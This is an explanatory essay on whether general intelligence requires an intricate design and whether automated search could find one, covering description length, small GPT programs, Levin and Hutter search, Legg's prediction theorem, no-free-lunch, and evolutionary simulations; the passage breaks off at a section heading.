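# How complex a general intelligence must be, and whether simple search could find its design

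## What the question asks, and the main answers given to it

Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, rather than one task such as playing chess or labelling photographs. Researchers have long disagreed about what such a machine would need. Some expect a few general principles applied on a large scale, while others expect an intricate arrangement of many specialised parts, most of them useless without the rest. An automated search might find a simple design, or one that can be reached through a series of small improvements, even if the people running the search could not explain why the design works. If the design is intricate and small improvements don't lead to it, somebody would probably have to work it out deliberately.

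General intelligence has no settled definition. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) defines it only as AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. Michael Nielsen, in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, requires capabilities that match or exceed human thinking. Here the term means a single system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This definition is vague, but few of the arguments depend on its exact boundaries.

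The question asks how long the shortest adequate design is and how hard that design is to find. A design's length does not determine how hard it is to find. A random 100-bit password fits on one line, yet someone guessing blindly needs about 6 × 10^29 tries on average. A very long design may be easy to find if each small addition improves on what was there before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI since the early 2000s, drew the same distinction in 2008 in the comments under his essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. He wrote that we should first ask whether compact insights exist, and then whether anyone is likely to reach them in reasonable time.

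For the first half there is a standard measure, description length: the number of bits needed to write a thing down. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the formal version, known as Kolmogorov complexity:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. An AI designer can use any adequate system, so the relevant quantity is the smallest K(x) among all adequate systems. No general procedure computes K, so a working program sets only an upper limit on this quantity, and a shorter one might also work.

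### What a design consists of

A very small language model illustrates most of the vocabulary. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher known for teaching the subject through short programs, published *microgpt*, 200 lines of plain Python that train a GPT, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and then generate text with it. The training text is a list of about 32,000 first names.

The program contains a handful of reusable parts, called components. An attention layer lets the letter being processed draw on the letters before it. A small two-layer network then works on each position separately. An activation function between the two layers applies a simple rule, which in this program replaces negative numbers with zero. Another component, the learning rule, adjusts the network after each mistake. A memory store or a tool such as a calculator would also count as a component, even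 though it lies outside the network.

The architecture is the arrangement of the network's components, which the designer fixes before training. Attention comes first, then the two-layer network, each adding its output to its input, and the pair can be repeated any number of times. The weights (or parameters) are the numbers inside this arrangement. There are 4,192 of them here, and they start out random. During training the program takes a name, predicts each letter from the earlier ones, and computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct letter. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. After 1,000 rounds the loss has fallen from about 3.3, the value for blind guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, and the program prints plausible invented names such as "karia".

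Unlike *microgpt*, a commercial system usually also has a scaffold, which is code around the trained model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps.

A search here means a process that changes a system's design, whereas training changes only the weights within a fixed architecture. The search tests a new architecture, learning rule or scaffold, records its score, and uses the scores so far to choose what to try next.

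### Three places for complexity

If a finished mind is complex, its complexity may be in the design that people write, in the data or environment it learns from, or in the learned weights. Early chess programs that encoded the knowledge of strong players had much of their complexity in the design. A language model has a short design but learns an enormous number of weights from an enormous amount of text.

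The bits in the weights need not all have come from the text, as AlphaZero shows. This program learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. Its inputs were the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both easy to describe, and the result was a large network with superhuman play. Finzi and colleagues treat this as a puzzle for information theory. By the Kolmogorov measure, AlphaZero's weights contain hardly any information, because a short program (rules, algorithm, random seed) regenerates them. But that measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. An observer with limited computing power must either do the computation or have the weights already, and for such an observer the weights hold a great deal of structure. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

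So a complicated mind does not require a complicated design or complicated data, because computation can produce the rest of the complexity. AlphaZero shows this more clearly than any language model, since its abilities can't be attributed to text written by intelligent people, though it is also a far narrower system.

### The arithmetic of a minimal GPT

Suppose a bare GPT takes 500 lines of code, with 40 characters per line and 8 bits per character. That makes 160,000 bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, a hundred million times as many.

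Both numbers are rough, but the gap between them remains after any reasonable correction. Karpathy's earlier project *nanoGPT*, which reproduces the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, has about 300 lines for the model and 300 for the training loop. His *nanochat*, which Willison describes as a complete ChatGPT-style system with training, text generation and a web page to chat in, has about 8,000. Counting 16 bits per weight overstates how much information the weights contain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style networks on random data, which can only be memorised, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of such estimates at 2 to 4. Morris and colleagues' models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure to a trillion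 is an extrapolation.

| What one writes down or stores | Size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| *microgpt* | 200 lines | 64,000 |
| The 500-line GPT | 500 lines | 160,000 |
| *nanoGPT* | about 600 lines | about 190,000 |
| *nanochat* | about 8,000 lines | about 2.6 million |
| Content of a trillion weights, at 3.6 bits each | 10^12 weights | 3.6 × 10^12 |
| Storage of a trillion weights, at 16 bits each | 10^12 weights | 1.6 × 10^13 |

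What does the comparison leave out? Libraries, to begin with. Most short AI programs call on PyTorch, a large body of code that computes how each weight affects the loss. In the formal theory this hardly matters: K changes by at most a constant when one programming language replaces another. But the constant can be far larger than a program of 500 lines. *microgpt* is useful here because it does the calculus itself, in a single short class, and still fits in 200 lines. The libraries supply speed and convenience; they do not conceal some further secret of the algorithm. (It still needs Python, of course.)

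The training data are a more serious omission from the 500 lines. Nielsen puts the information content of English at about one bit per letter. A token, the unit of text that a commercial model reads, averages roughly four letters, so a trillion tokens hold about 4 × 10^12 bits. Production models train on several trillion tokens, which is as much information as their weights can hold. People also deduplicate the text, filter it for quality and choose the mixture, and the 500 lines include none of this work.

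Tuning adds almost nothing to the length of the design but a great deal to the work of finding it. The learning rate in *microgpt* is 0.01, which takes a few characters to write. Karpathy explains that at full size, the right settings depend on the size of the model, the batch and the dataset, that a mistake can waste millions of dollars of computing, and that teams run many smaller experiments before they commit themselves. Most of the failed experiments behind a successful 500-line program don't appear in its code.

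Karpathy says that his 200 lines contain the full algorithm and that everything else is efficiency. This is a fair claim about the length of the design, but it is less reassuring about the difficulty of finding one, because a search cannot score a design that is too slow to train, even if the design is sound in principle. The 200 lines also produce only a list of invented names. The arithmetic shows that the written part of a modern language model can be very short. It would show the same about general intelligence only if a large enough model of this kind were generally intelligent.

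### How many mechanisms?

The case for many mechanisms has usually started from the brain. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, developed a theory he called the Society of Mind in the 1970s and 1980s. It holds that intelligence comes from a large number of simple processes, or "agents", that all differ from one another. Nielsen quotes a passage in which Minsky credits "our vast diversity" for what minds can do and denies that one perfect principle lies behind it. In a 1994 reply to reviewers, Minsky appealed to anatomy, noting that the brain has hundreds of regions and nuclei with different architectures, and that many of them take part in demonstrably different mental activities.

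Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, took a similar but stricter view. He wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", and that its subsystems depend on each other like the organs of a body, so removing one can stop the whole from working rather than make it slightly less efficient. He blamed much of AI's record of failure on "physics envy", the hope that one equation-like idea, such as logic, parallelism or fuzziness, would explain everything. In his account, researchers tested each new idea, found it inadequate and discarded it instead of keeping it as a part.

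Yudkowsky's addition makes a large difference to search because a merely diverse collection can grow one useful member at a time, while an interdependent set may be worth nothing until the last piece is in place. The chance of getting all the pieces together by luck falls quickly as the number of pieces grows. In Yudkowsky's example, if five parts of an eye each occurred independently in a fifth of a population, one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. A search can avoid relying on such luck only where it gets partial credit, meaning that an incomplete combination raises its score.

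Nielsen finds the argument from anatomy interesting but unconvincing. One law of gravitation accounts for the motion of comets, planets and tides, though they look like separate subjects, and the brain's regions might likewise share principles despite their apparent differences. This seems right, since the number of anatomical parts need not match the number of principles. But the reply shows only that shared principles are possible, as Nielsen acknowledges. He calls his preference for a simple algorithm a prejudice and defends it mainly as a fruitful attitude for a researcher.

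However, he did not believe that anyone would ever find a really short program, "anywhere up to a thousand lines of code", that implements artificial intelligence, or a really easily described neural network that does so. He advised working as though such a thing existed, but expecting to end up with something longer. Any verdict on his prediction depends on whether a training program counts by itself or together with its data and weights, which the prediction leaves unclear. François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of reasoning tests, seems to be more hopeful still. A March 2026 episode of the podcast Lightcone has a chapter on whether general intelligence could fit in 10,000 lines. According to Summify's machine-made summary, which deserves some caution, he thinks it might, with the code working on a large knowledge base. If the summary is accurate, Chollet too keeps the design short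 by putting much of the complexity elsewhere.

The best-known estimate on the other side is Clune's, that the finished machine may need "dozens or hundreds" of interacting parts, where notable past efforts had combined around six to thirteen. He describes the field's ordinary practice as a "manual path" with two phases. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one paper at a time, and then somebody has to combine them. His list of building blocks fills most of a page and includes convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image), attention, external memory, value functions and curriculum learning. Combining them would be hard because the parts can go together in many ways, a version of one part may work well with some partners and badly with others, and a fault would be hard to trace through a machine whose every part is itself opaque. He expects that the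 work might take a large team years or decades, something like an Apollo programme.

The difficulties of combination that Clune describes are real, but he got his number by counting techniques that had proved useful somewhere, and some of these may replace one another. As he points out, his table lists broad classes beside single instances of the same class, and he presents its entries as things that general AI might need. Finding out how many a working system does need would require removing parts and testing how the system performs without them.

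### Who or what should do the finding?

Clune himself proposes giving the work to what he calls an AI-generating algorithm. It has three pillars: algorithms that learn architectures, algorithms that learn the learning rules themselves, and algorithms that generate the environments in which a learner develops. He argues largely from history. Researchers in computer vision first tried to program sight by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors by hand and let a machine learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let the machine learn the whole system, which worked better. Clune expects the same to happen to the machinery of learning, and he could point to architectures found by search that held the record on two standard image-recognition tests. He adds that evolution, an unintelligent process, has already produced intelligence, that the approach can use whatever computing power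 becomes available, and that small teams can start on it at once. On balance he thinks this path will reach general intelligence first, with "high uncertainty", and he wants people to pursue both paths.

The weakest point in the plan is the score, as Clune acknowledges. If one tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that did best on IQ tests (an example he takes from Stanley and Lehman), every bacterium would score zero, so selection could not favor any of them. Worse, a score may reward steps that lead to a dead end. Clune prefers an open-ended search that keeps generating new challenges instead of aiming at a fixed target. He calls generating environments the least understood of the three pillars and probably the hardest.

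Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a similar recommendation from seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers built their knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped for a while, but general methods that made better use of growing computing power then overtook those systems. Sutton considers the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is close to Minsky's view. He concludes that people should not try to write those contents down, but should build in only the general "meta-methods" that can find and capture such complexity.

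Sutton's examples support leaving the contents of a mind to learning, but they don't show that its design can be left to search as well. The program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 searched through possible moves, but people had designed the program. Sutton's other cases mostly concern learning, which fills in weights and doesn't search for a new architecture. Even in vision, by Sutton's own account, the winning networks kept convolution and certain invariances that people had supplied. Clune extends the lesson to the design itself, and that extension needs its own evidence.

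In 2002, Yudkowsky expected human designers to have an advantage over blind search. Evolution has no foresight, so each step must be useful immediately, whereas a person can plan several new components as one upgrade and accept that none will be useful until all are ready. In his 2008 essay, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he attacks the wish to build intelligence without understanding it. He concedes that evolving an AI would eventually work, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. One of his objections is that people who do not know how their system works have no grounds for predicting that it will do anything good. Another is that people easily move from "we do not understand intelligence" to "intelligence cannot be understood", even though researchers' current ignorance is no evidence that intelligence is beyond understanding. Chemistry also looked impenetrable until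 people understood it, and then the work became much easier.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that some systems may be just a mass of details, with no short insight to find, and that anyone counting on insights should ask how often they come and how many more the problem needs. The two men had identified the empirical question, but neither had the evidence to settle it. The objection about prediction applies in full whatever the answer, even if a search did produce a general intelligence that nobody understood.

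### Five things people may supply

Few searches run without human help, and "the computer found it by itself" can describe very different amounts of help. People may supply any of five inputs:

- **The components.** A search that arranges attention layers did not invent attention.
- **The search space**, meaning the set of designs that the search is able to propose. If its authors admitted only sensible designs, even random sampling may do well.
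- **The starting design.** Improving a good network is a different achievement from reaching one from nothing.
- **The score.** Someone decided what to measure, and perhaps which cheap test could stand in for an expensive one.
- **Knowledge of the field.** This may enter through the rules for changing a design, or through an expert who looks at the results and restarts the search somewhere better.

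The list is a test for any claim that a search succeeded without human insight. Evolution passes, since no people supplied any of the five items, but Clune's own plan does not fully pass. He notes that someone has to choose what "materials" the learner is made of, though he thinks search will probably take over that choice too. He also notes that the reward for an environment generator is an open problem. One can also ask of the image recognition records who chose the operations and how many bad designs the search space had already ruled out.

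Knowledge of the field has become the hardest input to account for. A language model can propose the next design without human involvement, but it has learned from much of what researchers have published, including which combinations worked.

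## Mathematics and simulations: when search can find a combination of parts

Suppose that a working system needs 10 components, and that all 10 are somewhere on a list of 50. The number of ways to choose 10 from 50 is

50! / (10! × 40!) = 10,272,278,170

or about 1.03 × 10^10. Suppose also that each component comes in 5 variants, of which only one works. Every set then allows 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations of variants, which brings the total to about 10^17 designs. If only the complete design scores above zero, a search can do no better than try them one after another, and it will need about 5 × 10^16 trials on average. At a million trials a second, this would take some 1,600 years.

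Now change the score and nothing else. Let it rise whenever the design gains a correct component in the correct variant, and never otherwise. The search begins with an empty design and tests every possible first component, which takes at most 50 × 5 = 250 trials. It keeps the one that raised the score, tests the 49 × 5 = 245 possible second components, and continues until it has ten. The whole search takes at most

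5 × (50 + 49 + 48 + ... + 41) = 5 × 455 = 2,275

trials. Even if each trial were a training run lasting an hour, a single machine would finish in 95 days.

This difference has little to do with the number of parts. With 20 components to find on a list of 100, there are about 5 × 10^34 designs, but a search whose score rises with every correct part needs at most 9,050 trials, only four times as many as before. The number of trials rises sharply when several parts must be right at once before the score improves. The table uses the original problem and varies how many parts must be right together.

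| Correct parts needed for each rise in score | Trials needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,275 |
| 2 | 129,875 |
| 5 | about 10^10 |
| 10 | about 10^17 |

For groups of two, the search has to test every combination of variants for every pair of components, which takes 1,225 × 25 = 30,625 trials for the first pair alone.

Partial credit therefore matters much more than the number of parts, at least in an example this tidy. Real scores are noisier, and a wrong component may raise the score early on and lead to the kind of dead end Clune described. The example also assumes that someone has already supplied the list of 50.

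### Searching through every program

A search can also start with only a programming language, without any list. The computer scientist Leonid Levin described such a method in 1973, and *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Marcus Hutter, 2002) explains how it works. The method suits problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding two numbers whose product is a given number.

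Levin's method runs every program at once, but gives them unequal shares of the computer's time. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^−l, so each extra bit halves its share. Whenever a program prints an answer, the method checks it, and it stops at the first correct one. Suppose that some program of l bits produces a correct answer in t steps, including the check. Since this program receives only one step in every 2^l, it finishes when the computer has taken about

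2^l × t

steps in all. Nobody has to know in advance which program will succeed.

For a program of 10 bits, the factor 2^l is 1,024. If the program runs for a million steps, the search takes about a billion steps, or roughly a second on an ordinary processor. For a program of 100 bits, the factor is 1.27 × 10^30. If that program also runs for a million steps, the search takes more than 10^36 steps. A supercomputer doing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years, three times the age of the universe.

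By this standard even the shortest AI programs are very long. The 500-line GPT of the previous section, which a person can read in an afternoon, takes 160,000 bits as plain text. Even if compression reduced it to 10,000 bits, the factor would still be about 10^3,010, so no unguided search will ever find it.

People who supply the list of 50 components have already found the thousands of bits that the components contain. Picking out one of the 10^17 designs then takes only about 57 more bits, because 2^57 is slightly more than 10^17. Each further bit that people supply halves the work of a blind search.

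Hutter's own algorithm seems at first to escape the exponential factor. It starts from a formal specification of a problem, and it searches through proofs instead of programs, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) emphasises. Three processes run side by side. The first, with a tenth of the computing time, lists all possible proofs and picks out those which establish that some program p solves the problem within a time bound t_p. The second, with another tenth, calculates these bounds for the input at hand. The third uses the remaining 80 percent to run whichever program currently has the lowest bound. For an input x, the total time is at most

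5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

where p may be any program that has such a proof, and the constants c_p and d_p do not depend on x. On large enough inputs, and provided that the time bound is quick to compute, the method is at most about five times slower than the fastest provably correct program. This holds even if no human being has thought of that program.

The problem is the size of the constant c_p. If the proof is L bits long, Hutter's bound for c_p is 40 × 2^(L+1) multiplied by a term that grows with L². For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the bound exceeds 10^300 steps. The exponential running time of blind search is still there, but in a term that computer scientists usually ignore when they compare algorithms, as Hutter admits. He also writes that the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. General intelligence is surely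 one of these, since nobody has a formal specification against which to prove a program correct.

As a corollary, Hutter shows that a program can be about as short as the shortest one provably equivalent to the specification and still obey the same kind of time bound. A longer program therefore saves at most a fixed number of steps. But that number may again be astronomical, and a longer program may be worth having because it already contains a discovery that the short one would need 10^300 steps to repeat.

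### Limits on general methods

Hutter's result concerns exactly stated problems. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, instead asked how simple a program could be if it had to learn a very wide range of patterns.

His predictor reads a sequence of bits, one at a time, and guesses the next. It learns a sequence if from some point onwards all its guesses are right. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. Complexity is again K, the length of the shortest program that generates a sequence or, for a predictor, behaves as it does. Legg proved that if a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, then

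K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that depends on neither n nor p.

The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous bits. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and flipping its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that never fails on sequences generated by programs of up to n bits must itself be about n bits long. Legg also showed that predictors only slightly longer than n bits can achieve this.

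In any consistent formal system, there is a limit beyond which nobody can prove that any particular predictor has this power. Legg put the limit at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of system, and inferred that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That is a reason to expect trial and error, though either people or machines could do it.

The theorem does not prove that general intelligence needs an intricate design. The n bits it requires need not be many. It rules out only a program that must learn every sequence in a class and is much shorter than the most complex of them. It does not rule out a program of 160,000 bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to roughly 160,000. A program can also learn individual sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a trivial program that always guesses 0 will eventually be right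 about any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning.

Legg found that a single short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, from some point on. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute. If an ordinary physical process generates the data with a reasonable amount of computation, predicting them does not require a complex program. However, the short program is useless in practice because, after reading n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which for n = 100 is about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. Legg's results therefore leave room for a very short general learner but not, so far, for one that is practical to run.

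A version of Legg's theorem still holds when complexity takes running time into account. For each fast, simple predictor there is a fast, simple sequence that defeats it, because flipping each predicted bit takes almost no time. But producing that sequence requires a copy of the predictor, which an opponent could steal but a natural process like the weather presumably would not contain. The theorem rules out a short program that learns everything, but leaves open whether a short program could learn what people learn.

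The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, sets a similar limit on search. It compares search algorithms that never test the same design twice. Let f be an assignment of a score to every design, m the number of trials, a the algorithm, and d the list of scores that the algorithm finds. The theorem is that the sum

Σ P(d | f, m, a), taken over all possible assignments f,

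has the same value for every algorithm a. Averaged over all assignments with equal weight, careful improvement works no better than random choice, or than deliberately moving towards worse designs.

To see why, suppose there are three designs, each with a score of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible assignments of scores. If the search tests the first design and gets a 1, four assignments remain. The second design scores 1 in two of them, and so does the third, so the first result gives no guidance about where to look next. More trials do not change this, because across all possible assignments the scores already seen are unrelated to those not yet seen.

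The usual reply, which seems right, is that the world is structured. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores to designs, which is a very strange assumption because almost all of them have no pattern. Fewer than one in 10^29 can be described in even 100 fewer bits than a full list of the scores would take. In a typical assignment, similar designs have unrelated scores, whereas a small change to a real neural network often makes only a small difference to its performance. The theorem counts against a search that assumes nothing about its problem, but most searches assume a good deal, and they succeed when those assumptions fit the problem's regularities.

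It is harder to say how much structure to assume. In 2007 Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by average performance across all computable environments, with less weight on the more complex ones, appealing to Occam's razor to justify the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, since mathematics alone cannot show that shorter programs are more likely to describe the world. But a search for designs needs only the weaker assumption that the scores of the designs it tries have some usable regularity, which simulations can test.

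### Simulations with and without stepping stones

Genetic algorithms imitate natural selection. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of designs, usually written as strings of bits. It copies the high-scoring strings more often than the others, occasionally flips bits at random, and joins the front of one string to the back of another, an operation called crossover. John Holland, who developed the method, thought its power came from crossover combining good partial solutions, or "building blocks", that had arisen in different strings.

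Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, designed a problem that should have been ideal for combining parts. The goal was a string of 64 ones, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each complete block earned 8 points, and there were further points for completing certain neighbouring pairs of blocks, halves of the string, and the full string. With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm needed 590 generations on average over 50 runs, against 1,022 without crossover. The researchers then removed the points for pairs and halves, expecting the search to slow down, but it took only 427 generations.

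They blamed the size of the intermediate rewards. A string that completed two neighbouring blocks had such an advantage that its copies soon took over the population, carrying any wrong bits it had elsewhere. The population then lost blocks that other strings had already found. Large rewards for partial solutions can therefore do harm if they come too early, because the population settles on one partial design before the search has explored the rest.

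In a second study, *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest (1993) kept only the points for the eight separate blocks. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 trials on average, while a much simpler method, random-mutation hill climbing, needed 6,179. This method holds a single string, flips one random bit, and keeps the result unless the score falls. Two stricter hill climbers, which moved only when the score rose, never reached the goal in 256,000 trials. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the successful version worked because it accepted equal scores. A block with seven correct bits scores no more than a block with none, so a search has to move through many designs with equal scores before it finds the eighth bit. Howard and Sheppard (2004) report in *The Royal Road Not Taken* that many studies also found that hill climbing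 beat the genetic algorithm, although researchers offered different explanations.

For N blocks of K bits each, Mitchell and colleagues calculated that the successful hill climber needs about

2^K × N × (ln N + 0.577)

trials. Their more exact version of the formula predicts 6,549 for eight blocks of eight, close to the measured figure. Now keep the string at 64 bits and make the blocks larger. Four blocks of 16 take about half a million trials, and one block of 64 takes more than 10^19. Choosing the better algorithm saved a factor of ten in this problem, while doubling the block size costs a factor of about eighty. The pattern is the same as in the table of components, where the search pays exponentially for each group of parts that it must get right without any guidance.

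Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that would be N times faster than the hill climber. It would save each block as soon as it appeared and immediately combine it with the others. Its designer must know beforehand which blocks matter, so nobody could use it on a real problem.

A string of ones is a very artificial target. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) instead studied "digital organisms", small programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer, with occasional copying errors. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves but do nothing else. A program that performed a logic function on the numbers it received got extra processing time, so it could reproduce faster.

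Programs could get this reward for performing any of nine functions, and harder functions brought larger rewards. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit numbers and marks every position where they agree. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

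When all nine functions earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. The researchers then withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, in all 36 possible ways, with ten populations for each. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and at least once under every arrangement, so none of the eight rewards was essential. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations tested more designs on average, about 21.5 million against 12.2 million. This does not prove that EQU is unreachable without rewards for simpler functions, because fifty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent. But those rewards clearly made EQU much more likely to evolve.

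The programs arose step by step, although in their finished form they looked as though they could not have. In the population that the team examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Yet a single mutation had completed the function. Mutation had produced 27 of the 35 instructions, 26 of them before any program performed EQU, and 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. Yudkowsky argues that the subsystems of a mind depend on one another like organs. He may be right about the finished mind, but such dependence is poor evidence that small steps could not lead to it, because the parts may have been useful for something else along the way.

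Some of the steps reduced fitness. The mutation just before EQU in that population destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation of this kind one step earlier. A search that discarded every worse design would have missed those routes, though other routes existed.

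Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a function that simpler rewarded functions could lead up to. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such simpler steps. This is a good answer in biology, where the question is whether such a process can work at all. But the objection is still a problem for someone who wants search to replace human designers, because people chose the nine functions and set their rewards.

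Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, reached a similar result by a different method. They used logic circuits to model how technologies arise from combinations of earlier ones. Their system starts with a single NAND circuit and a list of "needs", each a table of the correct outputs for every possible input. At each step it wires together between 2 and 12 existing circuits at random. If the result meets a need more closely than any earlier circuit, or does the same job with fewer parts, the system saves it as a component for later combinations.

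Given a list of needs chosen to lead towards addition, the system took at most 64,000 steps to produce a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. More than 10^177,554 different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs, so random guessing would not have found this one. A broader list of needs made the search far slower, and some runs took over 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit, from the shorter list, the system did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

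That last result differs from Lenski's, where the search still succeeded when any one or two of the stepping stones went unrewarded. The digital organisms had several ways around a missing reward, while the route to the adders was narrow and depended on one intermediate goal. A person who knew how computers add numbers had put that goal on the list. Of the five human inputs, the random wiring took very little insight to design, but the score took a great deal.

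Arthur and Polak also replaced the useful functions with random tables of outputs, and the system often could not reach them. Random tables of intermediate size also worked poorly as stepping stones. This is roughly what one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. The system does well when complicated functions consist of simpler ones repeated in a pattern, as an 8-bit adder does, but random tables have no pattern to reuse.

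Their setting is also favourable because a computer can compare a circuit with its target exactly and almost instantly. Arthur, in *An Experiment in Evolution*, explains that technologies in general would be much harder to handle, since a computer could hardly tell whether combining papermaking with the Haber process (a way of making ammonia) would do anything useful. Combinations of AI components are probably somewhere in between, because a computer can score them automatically, but each score may require a training run.

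### Separable parts or synergy

Whether a partly correct design for a mind works better than one with none of the right parts depends on how the parts work together, and two older arguments about this reach opposite conclusions. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems tend to consist of stable, nearly separable parts. He told a story about two watchmakers who each make watches from 1,000 pieces. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he has to put it down. The other makes small assemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and then joins ten larger assemblies into a watch.

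Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a piece. The first watchmaker must make 1,000 additions in a row without an interruption, and on average he will make about 2.3 million additions for every finished watch. The second builds 111 small assemblies and loses at most one unfinished assembly when he is interrupted, so on average he needs fewer than 1,200 additions. Simon concluded that complex systems will evolve much faster if they have stable intermediate forms, and that we should expect to find such forms in the systems around us. He called these systems nearly decomposable, meaning that they have strong interactions within each part and weak ones between parts, so one can understand or change a part without attending closely to the rest.

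The parable is persuasive about assembly, but it leaves out the difficulty of discovery because both watchmakers already know how to make a watch. A search must find the design, so it needs some sign that a stable small assembly is also the right one. Near-decomposability helps only if a part can receive credit before the whole exists, either because it is useful by itself or because somebody has written a separate test for it.

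Ben Goertzel, who has long tried to build general intelligence from cooperating components, doubts that the parts of a mind give such signs. In his view, which he calls cognitive synergy, a mind has several kinds of memory and several learning processes suited to them, such as logical reasoning, perception and the learning of skills. Each process alone soon faces too many possibilities to examine, and makes progress only by drawing on the others. If so, a system with most of its components might show only a small fraction of the final ability, and the rest would come late and suddenly.

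The 50-component example gives an idea of what this would cost. Suppose that the score stays at zero until any 7 of the 10 correct parts are together, and that each further part then raises it. A blind search will find some correct set of seven after about 65 billion trials on average:

(99,884,400 × 5^7) / 120 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10

Here 99,884,400 is the number of ways to choose 7 components from 50, and 120 is the number of ways to choose 7 from the 10 correct ones. The last three parts need at most 630 more trials. The total is far smaller than the 5 × 10^16 trials of the all-or-nothing case, but still far too large if every trial is a training run.

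Goertzel's claim is plausible, and it would explain why ambitious combinations of AI components have often looked unimpressive. But it is hard to refute, because its defenders can call any disappointing system unfinished. The digital organisms show that heavy interdependence among the parts of a finished system does not rule out finding it by search. If smaller combinations of cognitive parts are useful, even for something other than general intelligence, a search may be able to build on them.

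People can help the search by writing separate tests for perception, memory, planning and so on, as Arthur and Polak did for the functions of their circuits. But the component that does best on its own test may not be the one that works best with the others, and whoever writes the tests must already have a fair idea of which parts are needed. Arthur and Polak's search depended on someone knowing that a machine that adds long numbers should first be able to add two bits and a carry.

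## Biology: what evolution and the brain show

Evolution produced general intelligence through a search with a very simple rule and no foresight. Mutations altered genes whether or not the change would help, and selection preserved the versions whose carriers left more descendants. No engineer wrote separate tests for perception and memory. The search took about four billion years to produce people, and it needed an enormous number of trials and a world in which slightly cleverer animals often did slightly better than their rivals.

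*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses versions of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec drew an analogy with birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before engineers achieved it. In one version of the argument, evolution produced human intelligence blindly, so the problem cannot be extremely hard and engineers will probably solve it too, by whatever method. In another, engineers would run something like evolution on computers. Both versions assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, but the fact that it evolved does not establish this by itself.

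### Why one success proves so little

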